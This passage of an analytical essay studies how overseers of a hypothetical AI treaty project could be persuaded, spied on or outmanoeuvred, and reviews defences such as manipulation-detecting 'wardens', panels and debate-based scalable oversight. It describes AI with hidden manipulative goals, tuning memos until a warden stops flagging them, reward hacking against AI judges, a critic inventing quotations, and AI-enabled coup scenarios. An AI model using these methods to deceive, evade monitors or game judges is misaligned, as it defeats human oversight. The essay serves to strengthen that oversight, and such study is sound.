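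Members of a parliament also have staff, who can check claims overnight and note what a memorandum omits. This gives members time that a participant in a 14-minute chat does not have. But someone on the staff still has to read the AI's arguments, and a second adviser helps only if the two prepare their advice separately.

Repeated contact with AI can either teach people to resist it or give them false confidence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) found that AI became less persuasive over a series of interactions, while human persuaders did not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people learn from an adviser's record. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an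 AI. One version always argued for the right answer, and another for the wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, they could not tell the two apart, and the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that was always right. People relied on the AI heavily from the beginning and stopped only when they saw that it was wrong.

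The project's overseers would get such feedback only on claims they could later check. Jones and colleagues also found that a good record increased people's trust in AI more than it did their trust in other people. An assembly that has seen the project's AI be right about software might therefore trust it too much on safety.

Overseers have career reasons to be careful that volunteers lack. An inspector who approves a dangerous experiment may lose her job and her reputation, and a member of parliament who has publicly opposed the project will find it awkward to change sides. But careers can also make overseers easier to persuade. A member whose constituency hopes for a new data center already has a reason to agree with the director, so the AI only has to give her an argument she can repeat to her constituents.

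The director also has a reputation to protect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain about campaign contacts they might receive. People found contacts less acceptable, and trusted the organizations behind them less, when the contacts were openly persuasive rather than informative, or when they came from a chatbot rather than a human campaigner. A director who sent an AI to argue with members might therefore annoy them. She could avoid this by delivering the AI's arguments herself.

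### A second AI that listens in

One defence is to give the listener her own AI, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a *warden*. It reads the conversation as it happens and privately warns her when it sees signs of manipulation. It cannot block or change messages, so she still decides.

The test involved 120 people recruited online, who each discussed four decisions with an AI. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, picked a business strategy and invested in a fund. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with a high broker's fee. People made the choice that served the AI's goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. Both figures include people who would have made that choice anyway.

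The warden worked best in the investment case, where it cut the AI's success by 45 points. In the hiring case, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 points less often, partly because the warden falsely flagged ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer them.

The warden in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the one it watched. In simulations where AI systems also played the humans, the manipulator succeeded in 34.7 percent of conversations without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. A warden can therefore reduce manipulation without matching the AI it watches, at least when the gap is like that between a company's cheap and expensive models, but a superhuman AI might be much further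 ahead of its warden.

Unlike the manipulators in the experiment, the treaty project could also prepare for a warden. If the director's staff knew which model the assembly used, they could rewrite a memorandum until a copy of the warden no longer flagged it. A warden that sees only the conversation also has no information about the three bad safety tests. Wachowiak and colleagues designed it to recognize manipulation. To catch selective argument, it would need access to the project's records and enough ability to find what was missing.

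### Telling overseers what the AI is trying to do

In some settings, a simple warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the AI's effect on political opinions by about 48 percent. Also telling people which way the AI would argue had no detectable further effect.

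A label that only identifies a chatbot as an AI does not make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Nearly everyone had already realized they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

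Overseers might gain less than this, because they already know that the director wants their approval. They know much less about how she wants to get it, so the assembly could require the project to hand over the instructions it gave its AI when preparing a submission. Members would learn more from an instruction to avoid mentioning the failed tests than from any general warning. The project could hand over false instructions, so inspectors would have to compare them with the original logs.

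Warnings have worked less well against strong evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used AI to argue people out of conspiracy theories. It made no difference whether participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. An AI instructed only to inform them did about as well as one instructed to persuade them. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show that warnings protect people from weak arguments while leaving them open to good ones.

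Suspicion also has drawbacks. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that a chatbot was politically biased. Those participants found it less persuasive, but they also became less willing to let AI challenge their views again and trusted AI chatbots less in general. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust from their milder warning. An assembly that dismissed everything the project's AI had helped to write would be safe from manipulation but would learn very little.

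### Rules for hearing the case

Parliaments and courts already have rules about who may speak, for how long and in what form. Such rules are attractive against an advocate whose methods nobody fully understands, because overseers can apply them even if they cannot recognize manipulation.

#### Limits on length and pace

The experiment with the slowed-down AI is the best evidence for limiting length and pace. The limits removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, but it still moved opinions about as much as they did, and roughly 70 percent as much as it had at full speed. The limits also had to be severe, cutting the average message length by about 80 percent. When Costello and colleagues only halved the length of their AI's answers, it remained just as effective.

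The assembly could not learn much about a research program from messages of 55 words. It would do better to limit the number of claims to as many as its staff can check. If checking a claim takes half an hour, the staff would need 18.5 hours for the 37 claims in an ordinary AI conversation and six hours for the 12 in a slow one. A superhuman AI would presumably choose its 12 claims very well, but the staff could find out whether they were true.

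#### Written evidence

Putting the AI's claims in writing gives staff time to check them and leaves a record that someone can later hold against the director. If the AI spoke privately to all 120 members and made 37 different claims to each, staff would have 4,440 claims to check. With one public document, every member sees the same claims and an outside expert can challenge them.

But the experiments that showed AI's advantage in persuasion used writing. Costello and colleagues found that a single written message tailored to the reader worked about as well as a conversation. Tailoring itself may matter less than people fear, since Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving the manipulator a profile of its target, though their experiment was small and the profiles were short. Personal data gathered by spying could be more useful. Spoken hearings might suit human overseers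 better, because they can watch the director answer without preparation. Nobody has yet run the debaters' experiment face to face, though, and overseers would lose this advantage if an AI gave the director answers through an earpiece.

#### Opposing advocates

An assembly could pay somebody to argue the other side of every request. Such debate is mainly meant to help a weaker judge find the right answer, but it may also protect against persuasion, even if the opponent is less persuasive than the AI. In the debaters' experiment, AI moved opinions by 12.9 points and a champion debater by 8.3. If one listener heard both and the effects offset each other, the AI would still move opinion by 4.6 points. That is a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues never had the two argue against each other in front of one listener. The AI might do better than this if it could answer its opponent.

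The opponent would need access to the project's records, since someone who sees only the director's memorandum can do little except question its logic. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might change as many minds as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The debaters had only eight hours to collect evidence.

#### Rotation and delay

The US nuclear commission rotates inspectors to stop them from growing too close to plant staff. Rotation may backfire against AI persuasion, because the experiments on repeated contact suggest that newcomers rely heavily on AI and that experience, at least with feedback, makes people harder to mislead. The treaty states could instead have experienced inspectors question the project and report the facts, and leave the decision to people who had never spoken to the project. Newcomers could also start by studying past cases in which the project's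 claims turned out to be false.

A simpler option is to delay the vote. Since much of the AI's effect fades, the assembly could hear a request at one session and vote at the next, three months later, with no new submissions in between. Nobody knows how much of the effect would remain after three months, because the follow-up came later than that. Members would also forget true information, so they would need to have the staff's written checks with them when they voted.

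#### Decisions by panels

A panel protects against persuasion only if each member is more likely to resist than to give in. The table assumes that the results of the warden experiment apply to each member of a five-person panel, and that the members decide separately. It also assumes that a sound proposal convinces each member 90 percent of the time without a warden, and 8.6 points less with one.

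| | One member | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation succeeds, no warden | 65% | 77% | 12% |
| Manipulation succeeds, with warden | 30% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Sound proposal passes, no warden | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| Sound proposal passes, with warden | 81% | 95% | 36% |

A majority vote increases the risk if there is no warden, because the manipulator persuades most members most of the time. When a warden is present, taking a majority vote nearly halves the risk and still lets through 95 percent of sound proposals.

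Real members hear the same presentation and watch one another's reactions, so they do not decide separately. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants found an AI persuader more convincing when another listener acted persuaded than when that listener resisted, although neither case differed significantly from the control condition. Panel members could reduce this influence by writing down their views before they discuss the case. They could also refuse private briefings, which might let the project win over the most respected member first.

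Requiring all five to agree would almost rule out successful manipulation, but it would block about 40% of sound proposals even if a warden raised no false alarms. The assembly could require unanimity for decisions it cannot reverse, such as letting a model leave the laboratory, and use majority votes for the rest.

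## Surveillance of overseers and political manoeuvre against them

A panel whose members decide separately gives less protection if the organization already knows how each is leaning. The organization could learn this by spying on them, which is usually illegal, though powerful bodies have done it. It could also weaken its overseers by lawful means, such as influencing who sits on the panel.

### What an organization gains by watching its overseers

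Advance warning of inspections is the most obvious gain, since the treaty project can then behave well whenever it expects a visit.

Knowing what the inspectors are working on can also expose their sources. Suppose an inspector drafts a question about an experiment that only six people knew of. If the director sees the draft, she has six suspects and time to deal with them before the question is asked. If she punishes one of them, other employees will notice. In the earlier example, each person who knew of a breach had a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If fear halves that figure and ten people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 40 to 22 percent.

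A director facing dismissal can save effort by forecasting votes. Suppose dismissing her takes two-thirds of the assembly, or 80 of its 120 members, and 70 have decided to dismiss her, 30 have decided to keep her and 20 are unsure. She needs only 11 of those 20 to survive, and if she knows who they are she can ignore everyone else. Good AI could work out much of this from speeches and past votes, without spying. Access to private messages would also show what each member really doubts and might want in return for support.

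The director can use private affairs to put pressure on members of the oversight body, and may not have to threaten anyone. A member with a hidden debt or illness may ask fewer questions merely because they suspect that the project's staff know about it. This harm is very hard to detect because the only evidence is the questions the member didn't ask.

### Computers that the CIA shared with the Senate

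In 2009 the US Senate's intelligence committee began to study how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Its staff read the records at a CIA facility, on a network that the CIA built and ran. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, and the CIA's director at the time agreed by letter that the CIA would enter the staff's part of the network only to maintain it, but they never signed a formal agreement.

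By January 2014, some CIA personnel suspected that Senate Intelligence Committee staff had obtained internal summaries that the agency had not meant to give them. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), two agency lawyers then had three computer specialists look through the staff's files on three occasions in four days. The lawyers told another team that the CIA director, John Brennan, had ordered the work, but the inspector general found no evidence that he knew of it. Brennan ordered a halt on January 14, but the agency's security office, apparently unaware of his order, then searched the staff's emails.

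In February the CIA reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. The CIA's inspector general found that the referral had no factual basis and that its author had relied on inaccurate information. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side (CIA Office of Inspector General, *Summary of Report*, 2014).

The affair came to light because Brennan went to Feinstein on January 15 to complain about her staff. She accused the CIA of searching the committee's computers, which prompted the inspector general's investigation, and in March made the accusation public in a Senate speech. Brennan disputed the accusation for months. PBS's *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (2014) reports that he could not sustain that position after his own inspector general sided against the agency on each key point in July.

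Nobody lost a job over it. Brennan asked former senator Evan Bayh to chair a review board, whose other members were a former White House counsel and three senior CIA officers. In a statement published by the CIA (2015), Bayh said that the five employees had acted reasonably in a situation without clear rules, and that opening five of the staff's emails was a good-faith mistake. The board also rejected the inspector general's finding that the three specialists had been less than candid with him. Just Security, a law and policy site, has described a pattern in which the agency's managers override its inspector general and punish few people or none. The inspector general, David Buckley, resigned the same month, which the CIA called "coincidental", according to Defense One (2015).

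The search was meant to show how the overseers had obtained a document, and it put them at risk of prosecution. It did not stop the inquiry, and the committee published a summary of it in December 2014.

### Spying on inspectors and politicians

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states keep their promise to give up such weapons. In April 2018 it was examining the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Russia, an OPCW member, denied any part in the poisoning.

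Four Russian military intelligence officers arrived in the Netherlands on April 10, 2018. Three days later, Dutch military intelligence caught them trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from a car near its headquarters. DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that the men did not breach the OPCW's security. They had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands expelled them at once. It made the case public in October. The United States then charged all four, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

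The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* credits two Dutch intelligence services and their British counterparts with protecting the OPCW. The treaty project's inspectors would likewise depend on their host state for protection, which would be a problem if the laboratory were secretly working for that state.

From 2022 to 2023, the European Parliament investigated Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and similar products that let a customer see what is on someone's phone. EDRi's *PEGA Committee does not go all the way on spyware regulation* (2023) credits journalists and civil society groups with uncovering the spyware's use. According to the European Parliament, the targets included judges, politicians and officials. Greens/EFA's *Parliament calls for end to surveillance spyware* (2023) notes that they also included two of the parliament's own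 members, Diana Riba and Jordi Solé. Riba was a vice-chair of the inquiry.

In May 2023 the European Parliament's PEGA inquiry condemned abuses in several member states. According to the Parliament's *Spyware*, it found that governments had used spyware to monitor, intimidate and discredit opponents, journalists and civil society. The inquiry had to ask those same governments for evidence, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s PEGA Committee of Inquiry calls on Member States* notes that its members regularly complained about the governments' lack of cooperation. The inquiry had no power to punish anyone, though while it was at work Spain dismissed its intelligence chief in May 2022 and the head of Greece's intelligence service resigned that August.

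Most of the people targeted were political opponents or critics rather than overseers of the agencies involved, so this is a looser precedent than the other two. It still shows that governments could buy the means to watch a judge or a legislator.

### What AI changes

Spying on overseers used to require people. The CIA's search involved five employees and the operation in The Hague involved four officers, any of whom could have refused to take part or disclosed the operation. Someone also had to read what they collected. AI could do much of the spying and the reading.

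The UK AI Security Institute's test of December 2026, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network, gives an idea of what such an attack costs. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review its security. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

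At $168 an attempt, an attack on the offices of all nine treaty states would cost about $1,500, which nobody would notice in the laboratory's computing bill. But real overseers would not always face the conditions that favored the models in the test:

| Condition in the test | What it means for real overseers |
|---|---|
| The developer's safeguards were off | An outside customer would face them, but an organization with its own model might not |
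| Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | An inspectorate with a good security team might stop an attack halfway |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | The same attack might take longer, or fail, without it |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most offices are very different, and some of the differences help attackers |

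The test also had a single narrow goal and did not measure whether a model could read an inspectorate's plans for a year unnoticed, which is closer to what the director would want. However, Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

AI-assisted attackers have already reached one body that oversees AI companies. On October 22, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, detected an attack that its spokesperson called an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Systems of this kind hold private information about officials, though by mid-November investigators had found no evidence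 of a broad breach of staff data. Nobody has said who was responsible, and nothing suggests that an AI company was involved.

### Winning within the rules

An organization could outmanoeuvre its overseers without breaking any law. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore explain in *Rules for the World* (2004) how international bureaucracies acquire power that no state intended to give them. States defer to the bureaucracies' staff as experts and impartial servants of a good cause. The staff then decide how to classify a problem, and this largely determines which solutions look reasonable.

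One of their cases is the UN's refugee agency. States set it up at the start of 1951 for three years, to protect people uprooted by earlier events in Europe, and gave it very little money. Its staff kept finding people who fitted its purpose but not the exact terms of its mandate, and governments usually agreed to let it help them. It now works in well over 100 countries, and the UN removed the time limit in 2003. States allowed this growth partly because much of it was plainly good. The treaty project could grow in the same way if each extension cured a disease or stopped a cyberattack.

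Staff can also influence the rules while they are being written. Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) finds that international bureaucrats often help to design new organizations, and that states have less control over organizations that bureaucrats helped to design. If the project's lawyers drafted the inspectors' powers, a superhuman AI could help them find wording that seemed harmless and would matter only years later.

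#### The order of votes

Whoever writes the agenda can sometimes choose the result. Suppose the nine states must choose one of three research plans, which they rank as follows.

| States | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | A | B | C |
| Three states | B | C | A |
| Three states | C | A | B |

Six of the nine prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. If the director wants A, she can first propose a vote between B and C, which B wins, and then one between B and A, which A wins. If she wants C, she can first propose a vote between A and B, which A wins, and then one between A and C, which C wins.

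*Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried to influence a vote in their own flying club through its agenda. They helped write the agenda for a meeting about which aircraft to buy, and the members chose the fleet the two wanted. The method fails if most members agree on one option, or if they see what is happening and vote tactically. An AI that could forecast every state's preferences could predict when the method would work.

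#### Appointments and divided states

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes. It has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case, and every state must agree to each new appointment. The United States, which objected to many of the body's rulings, blocked appointments from 2017 onward. By December 2019 only one member remained, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

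If the treaty states appointed inspectors by the same rule, the director would need only one friendly government to keep posts empty. Even under majority voting, she would not need to win over all nine. She could offer one state a laboratory and another early access to a medicine, and remind a third that its rival wanted stricter inspections. Each step might be legal and even sensible by itself, and the assembly would have trouble seeing the pattern unless it knew about all of them.

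#### Delay

The Senate committee approved its report on the CIA in December 2012 and published the summary two years later, after long arguments with the agency over the report's accuracy and which passages to black out. The CIA did not cause all of the delay. But four weeks after publication, the other party took control of the Senate, and the committee's new chair asked government agencies to return their copies of the full report. If the delay had been slightly longer, the public might not have seen the summary.

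Delay would help the treaty project more, because its technology changes fast. If an answer arrives a day after a session, an assembly that meets four times a year loses three months, and by the next session the model that members asked about may have a successor. A superhuman AI could also cause delay by answering every question promptly but at such length that the assembly's staff would need a long time to read the answers.

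#### Too useful to punish

In December 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion, and the US Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that senior officials, concerned about the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank.

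By the time the treaty project committed a serious breach, its AI might be running the member states' cyber defenses and planning their hospitals. Shutting it down for a month could hurt them more than the breach did. The director would know this, which weakens deterrence even if the inspectors are excellent. In the earlier example, where the director stood to gain 1 from a breach and lose 4 if caught, a 20 percent chance of discovery was enough to deter her. If she thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that the states will dare to punish her, her expected loss if caught falls from 4 to 1, and the chance of discovery has to rise to 50 percent to deter her.

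### A small group with sole use of the best AI

Banks and bureaucracies face rivals and governments with lawyers and strategists as good as their own. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if a few people had far better lawyers and strategists than everyone else.

The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design. It estimates that by 2030 a leading company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, each thinking much faster than a person. If everyone had such AI, rival groups could still keep one another in check. But rising costs, government centralization and AI that speeds up AI research could leave only one or a few projects at the frontier. Access could narrow further inside those projects, because security rules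 would keep most employees away from the most dangerous capabilities, AI would replace many of the researchers who now need access, and leaders could demand exemptions for themselves.

Those leaders might also be able to hide what they had, since outsiders cannot easily examine a system in internal use. They could use the system to plan a political strategy, write propaganda, and look for gaps in constitutional safeguards. They could also break into military systems or develop new weapons with hardly any staff who might report them. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

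The argument applies even to a group that starts out no stronger than the rest of society, but only if the group has a long lead in capability, few people have access, and there is time to turn better planning into money, allies or force before anyone reacts. A treaty project that was the only one of its kind would have a long lead almost by design. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks. One of its remedies is to give several independent parties, which would include overseers, access to the same capabilities.

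Much of this remains a forecast. Nobody has used AI to take over a state, and the argument assumes systems well beyond those of April 2025. The network test gives some support to the cyber part of the argument, but there is little direct evidence that AI can plan a political campaign against alert opponents.

### What could hold the group back

Spying on overseers can backfire, and that risk might deter a director who has seen it happen. The CIA's search turned a quarrel over documents into a scandal about the agency itself, and Russia's operation in The Hague ended with photographs of its officers in the world's newspapers. But the known cases are only the ones that somebody exposed. From the late 1960s, the US National Security Agency had Senator Frank Church, who led the Senate's 1975 inquiry into the intelligence agencies, on a watch list for intercepted communications. The public learned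 this only in 2013. Exposure also did very little harm to the CIA's employees.

Staff may refuse to help, or at least urge caution. According to Bayh, the two most senior of the five CIA employees had told others to avoid the Senate staff's own work. Brennan's order to stop was another check, but an imperfect one, since the security office still carried out a search afterwards. AI would have obeyed the order more reliably than people did, but it would have been just as reliable in obeying an order to continue, unless its developers had trained it to refuse.

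Overseers can harden their systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency thinks established defenses still work, but that AI leaves less room for mistakes. Two months earlier, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, had warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. After the network test, which involved methods its designers had not planned for, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience.

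Some protections do not depend on winning that contest. Unlike the Senate's staff, the treaty inspectors should not work on computers run by the organization they oversee. Bayh's board recommended a written agreement on who may enter a shared network and for what purpose. With one in place, a later review at least could not excuse an intrusion on the grounds that the rules were unclear. Inspectors can also keep some information off computers entirely. If they roll dice each morning to choose which site to visit, nobody can steal the plan the night before. This method cannot protect their sources or private lives.

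Strategic skill may also matter less than arms, money and law. The nine states would have police, courts and tax revenue, and they could cut off the laboratory's electricity without understanding anything its AI was doing. A brilliant plan does not help much if every step needs the consent of someone who can refuse. Many clever ministers in history lost power as soon as a less clever king stopped listening to them.

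Forethought would answer that a project with superhuman AI can use its skill to get the rest, by earning enormous sums, winning over officials and taking control of automated weapons. The strength of this answer depends largely on how much the states have handed over. If their soldiers are people and their hospitals can run without the project, the director has to persuade or deceive a great many people before she gains any real power. If the project's AI already runs the power stations and the drones, the states may still have the legal right to stop her, but she would control much of what they would need to enforce that right.

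## How AI could help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system

The treaty states' power to stop the director is of little use if they cannot tell when to use it, and their inspectors could not evaluate much of the relevant work on their own. AI could help them evaluate it. Researchers call this *scalable oversight*, a term for any method that lets a weaker judge, human or AI, supervise a stronger AI.

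Most of these methods began as ways to train AI. Developers reward a model for good answers, but this stops working when people can no longer tell which answers are good. An oversight body would instead use the methods to decide whether to accept a particular claim about the project's work.

### A debate, step by step

The best-known method is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed while at OpenAI. It has five steps:

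1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither has a reason to help the other.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where the judge should go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument without having to compare every advantage of each place, and trusts it because each debater had an incentive to choose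 its strongest point.

The method assumes that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true, but they give counting prime numbers as a case where it clearly is. The same procedure would work on the treaty project's log. Suppose the project's AI reports that 412 of a day's million actions sent a file out of the laboratory, when the true number is 413. An opposing AI has counted correctly and objects. The project's AI must then state how many of the 412 are in each half of the log. The two counts have to add up to 412, so at least one is false, and the opposing AI points to it. They repeat the process on that half, and after at most 20 rounds they disagree about a single entry, which an inspector can read for herself.

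The inspector has settled a question about a million entries by reading one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If a circuit of *s* elementary operations can compute the answer to a yes-or-no question, a judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. The result does not limit how much computation the debaters need, and the original theory of debate gave them unlimited computing power.

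### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is easy to prove composite but very hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

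Suppose the project's AI defends a false claim about safety in 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent can say only that there is an error somewhere. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. She can't distrust all long arguments, because true ones can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can also claim that they contain an error. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out some honest arguments for comparison. One already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

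*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes settling such a stalemate against the AI making the claim. That AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and a second AI gives each a probability of being true. The first must then pick one of these probabilities and show whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the first cannot do this and loses. The method also rejects true claims whose only available proofs fail if one small step is slightly doubtful. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which invalidated its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

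*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a simpler rule that lets the opponent object when an argument is too fragile. Suppose an AI says that a modeling assumption is sound because most published papers support it, and that two-thirds of them do. If in fact no more than half do, the AI has cited at least one-sixth of all the papers falsely. That is at least a quarter of the papers it cited (1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4), so an opponent who checks 11 of them at random has at least about a 96 percent chance of exposing the lie. But if the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false citation would overturn the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the new rule, the opponent can instead object that the argument is too fragile, and the AI loses.

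The saving grows when each paper's reliability depends on further evidence. If there are five layers and each item branches into 99 more, a complete check would cover about 9.5 billion items. Sampling with a one-in-four chance at each layer takes on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only to obtain verdicts.

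This helps the treaty inspectors with some claims much more than with others. "Most of our safety tests support this conclusion" could be true despite a few exceptions, and sampling the tests would expose it if it were false. But a single exception would refute "None of yesterday's million actions secretly served one member state." An opponent can point to that exception at once if it already knows where it is, but otherwise it has to search the log.

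### Winning by fooling the judge

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *judge hacking*. The danger is greatest when developers train a model to please a judge, because training then rewards the model for exploiting those mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) finds this failure in models trained against their own verdicts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied whether a debate opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker Google model judged whether each solution was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to track how many solutions were right. Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them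 by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

When a critic also attacked each of the model's solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed close to the truth for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model whose rewards were based on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small. It is more useful that accuracy then stayed near its peak, because in real use nobody would have the correct answers needed to know when to stop training.

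The critic also had to be restricted. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, and only a limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem. Letting the first model answer the critic partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

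This agrees with the experiment on champion debaters, in which limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead. Short statements protect both human and AI judges. But they also leave a critic less room to explain subtle errors, which the inspectors would most need help with.

Another protection is to let judges admit they don't know. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of just choosing a winner. If they can recognize a confusing debate and stay near 50 percent, a dishonest debater gains little from the confusion. An assembly could apply the same idea by refusing permission whenever its members remain unsure, though a project with urgent and useful work would press for approval.

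### One expert or two

The same 2023 study introduced *consultancy*, the method debate is usually compared with. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can only question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison with human judges.

In the experiment, 507 people recruited online answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, for example about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants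 then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

| What participants did | Right before | Right after | Clearly more than chance variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
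| Read a debate, with answers combined by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points. Consultancy did not raise accuracy but made people more confident, which is arguably worse than having no effect.

The result is not decisive. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be recovery from a bad start. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, few enough that chance alone could produce a nine-point difference between the final scores. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them. The questions also needed specialized knowledge more than long reasoning. A score of 57.6 percent is also poor for anyone deciding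 whether an experiment is safe.

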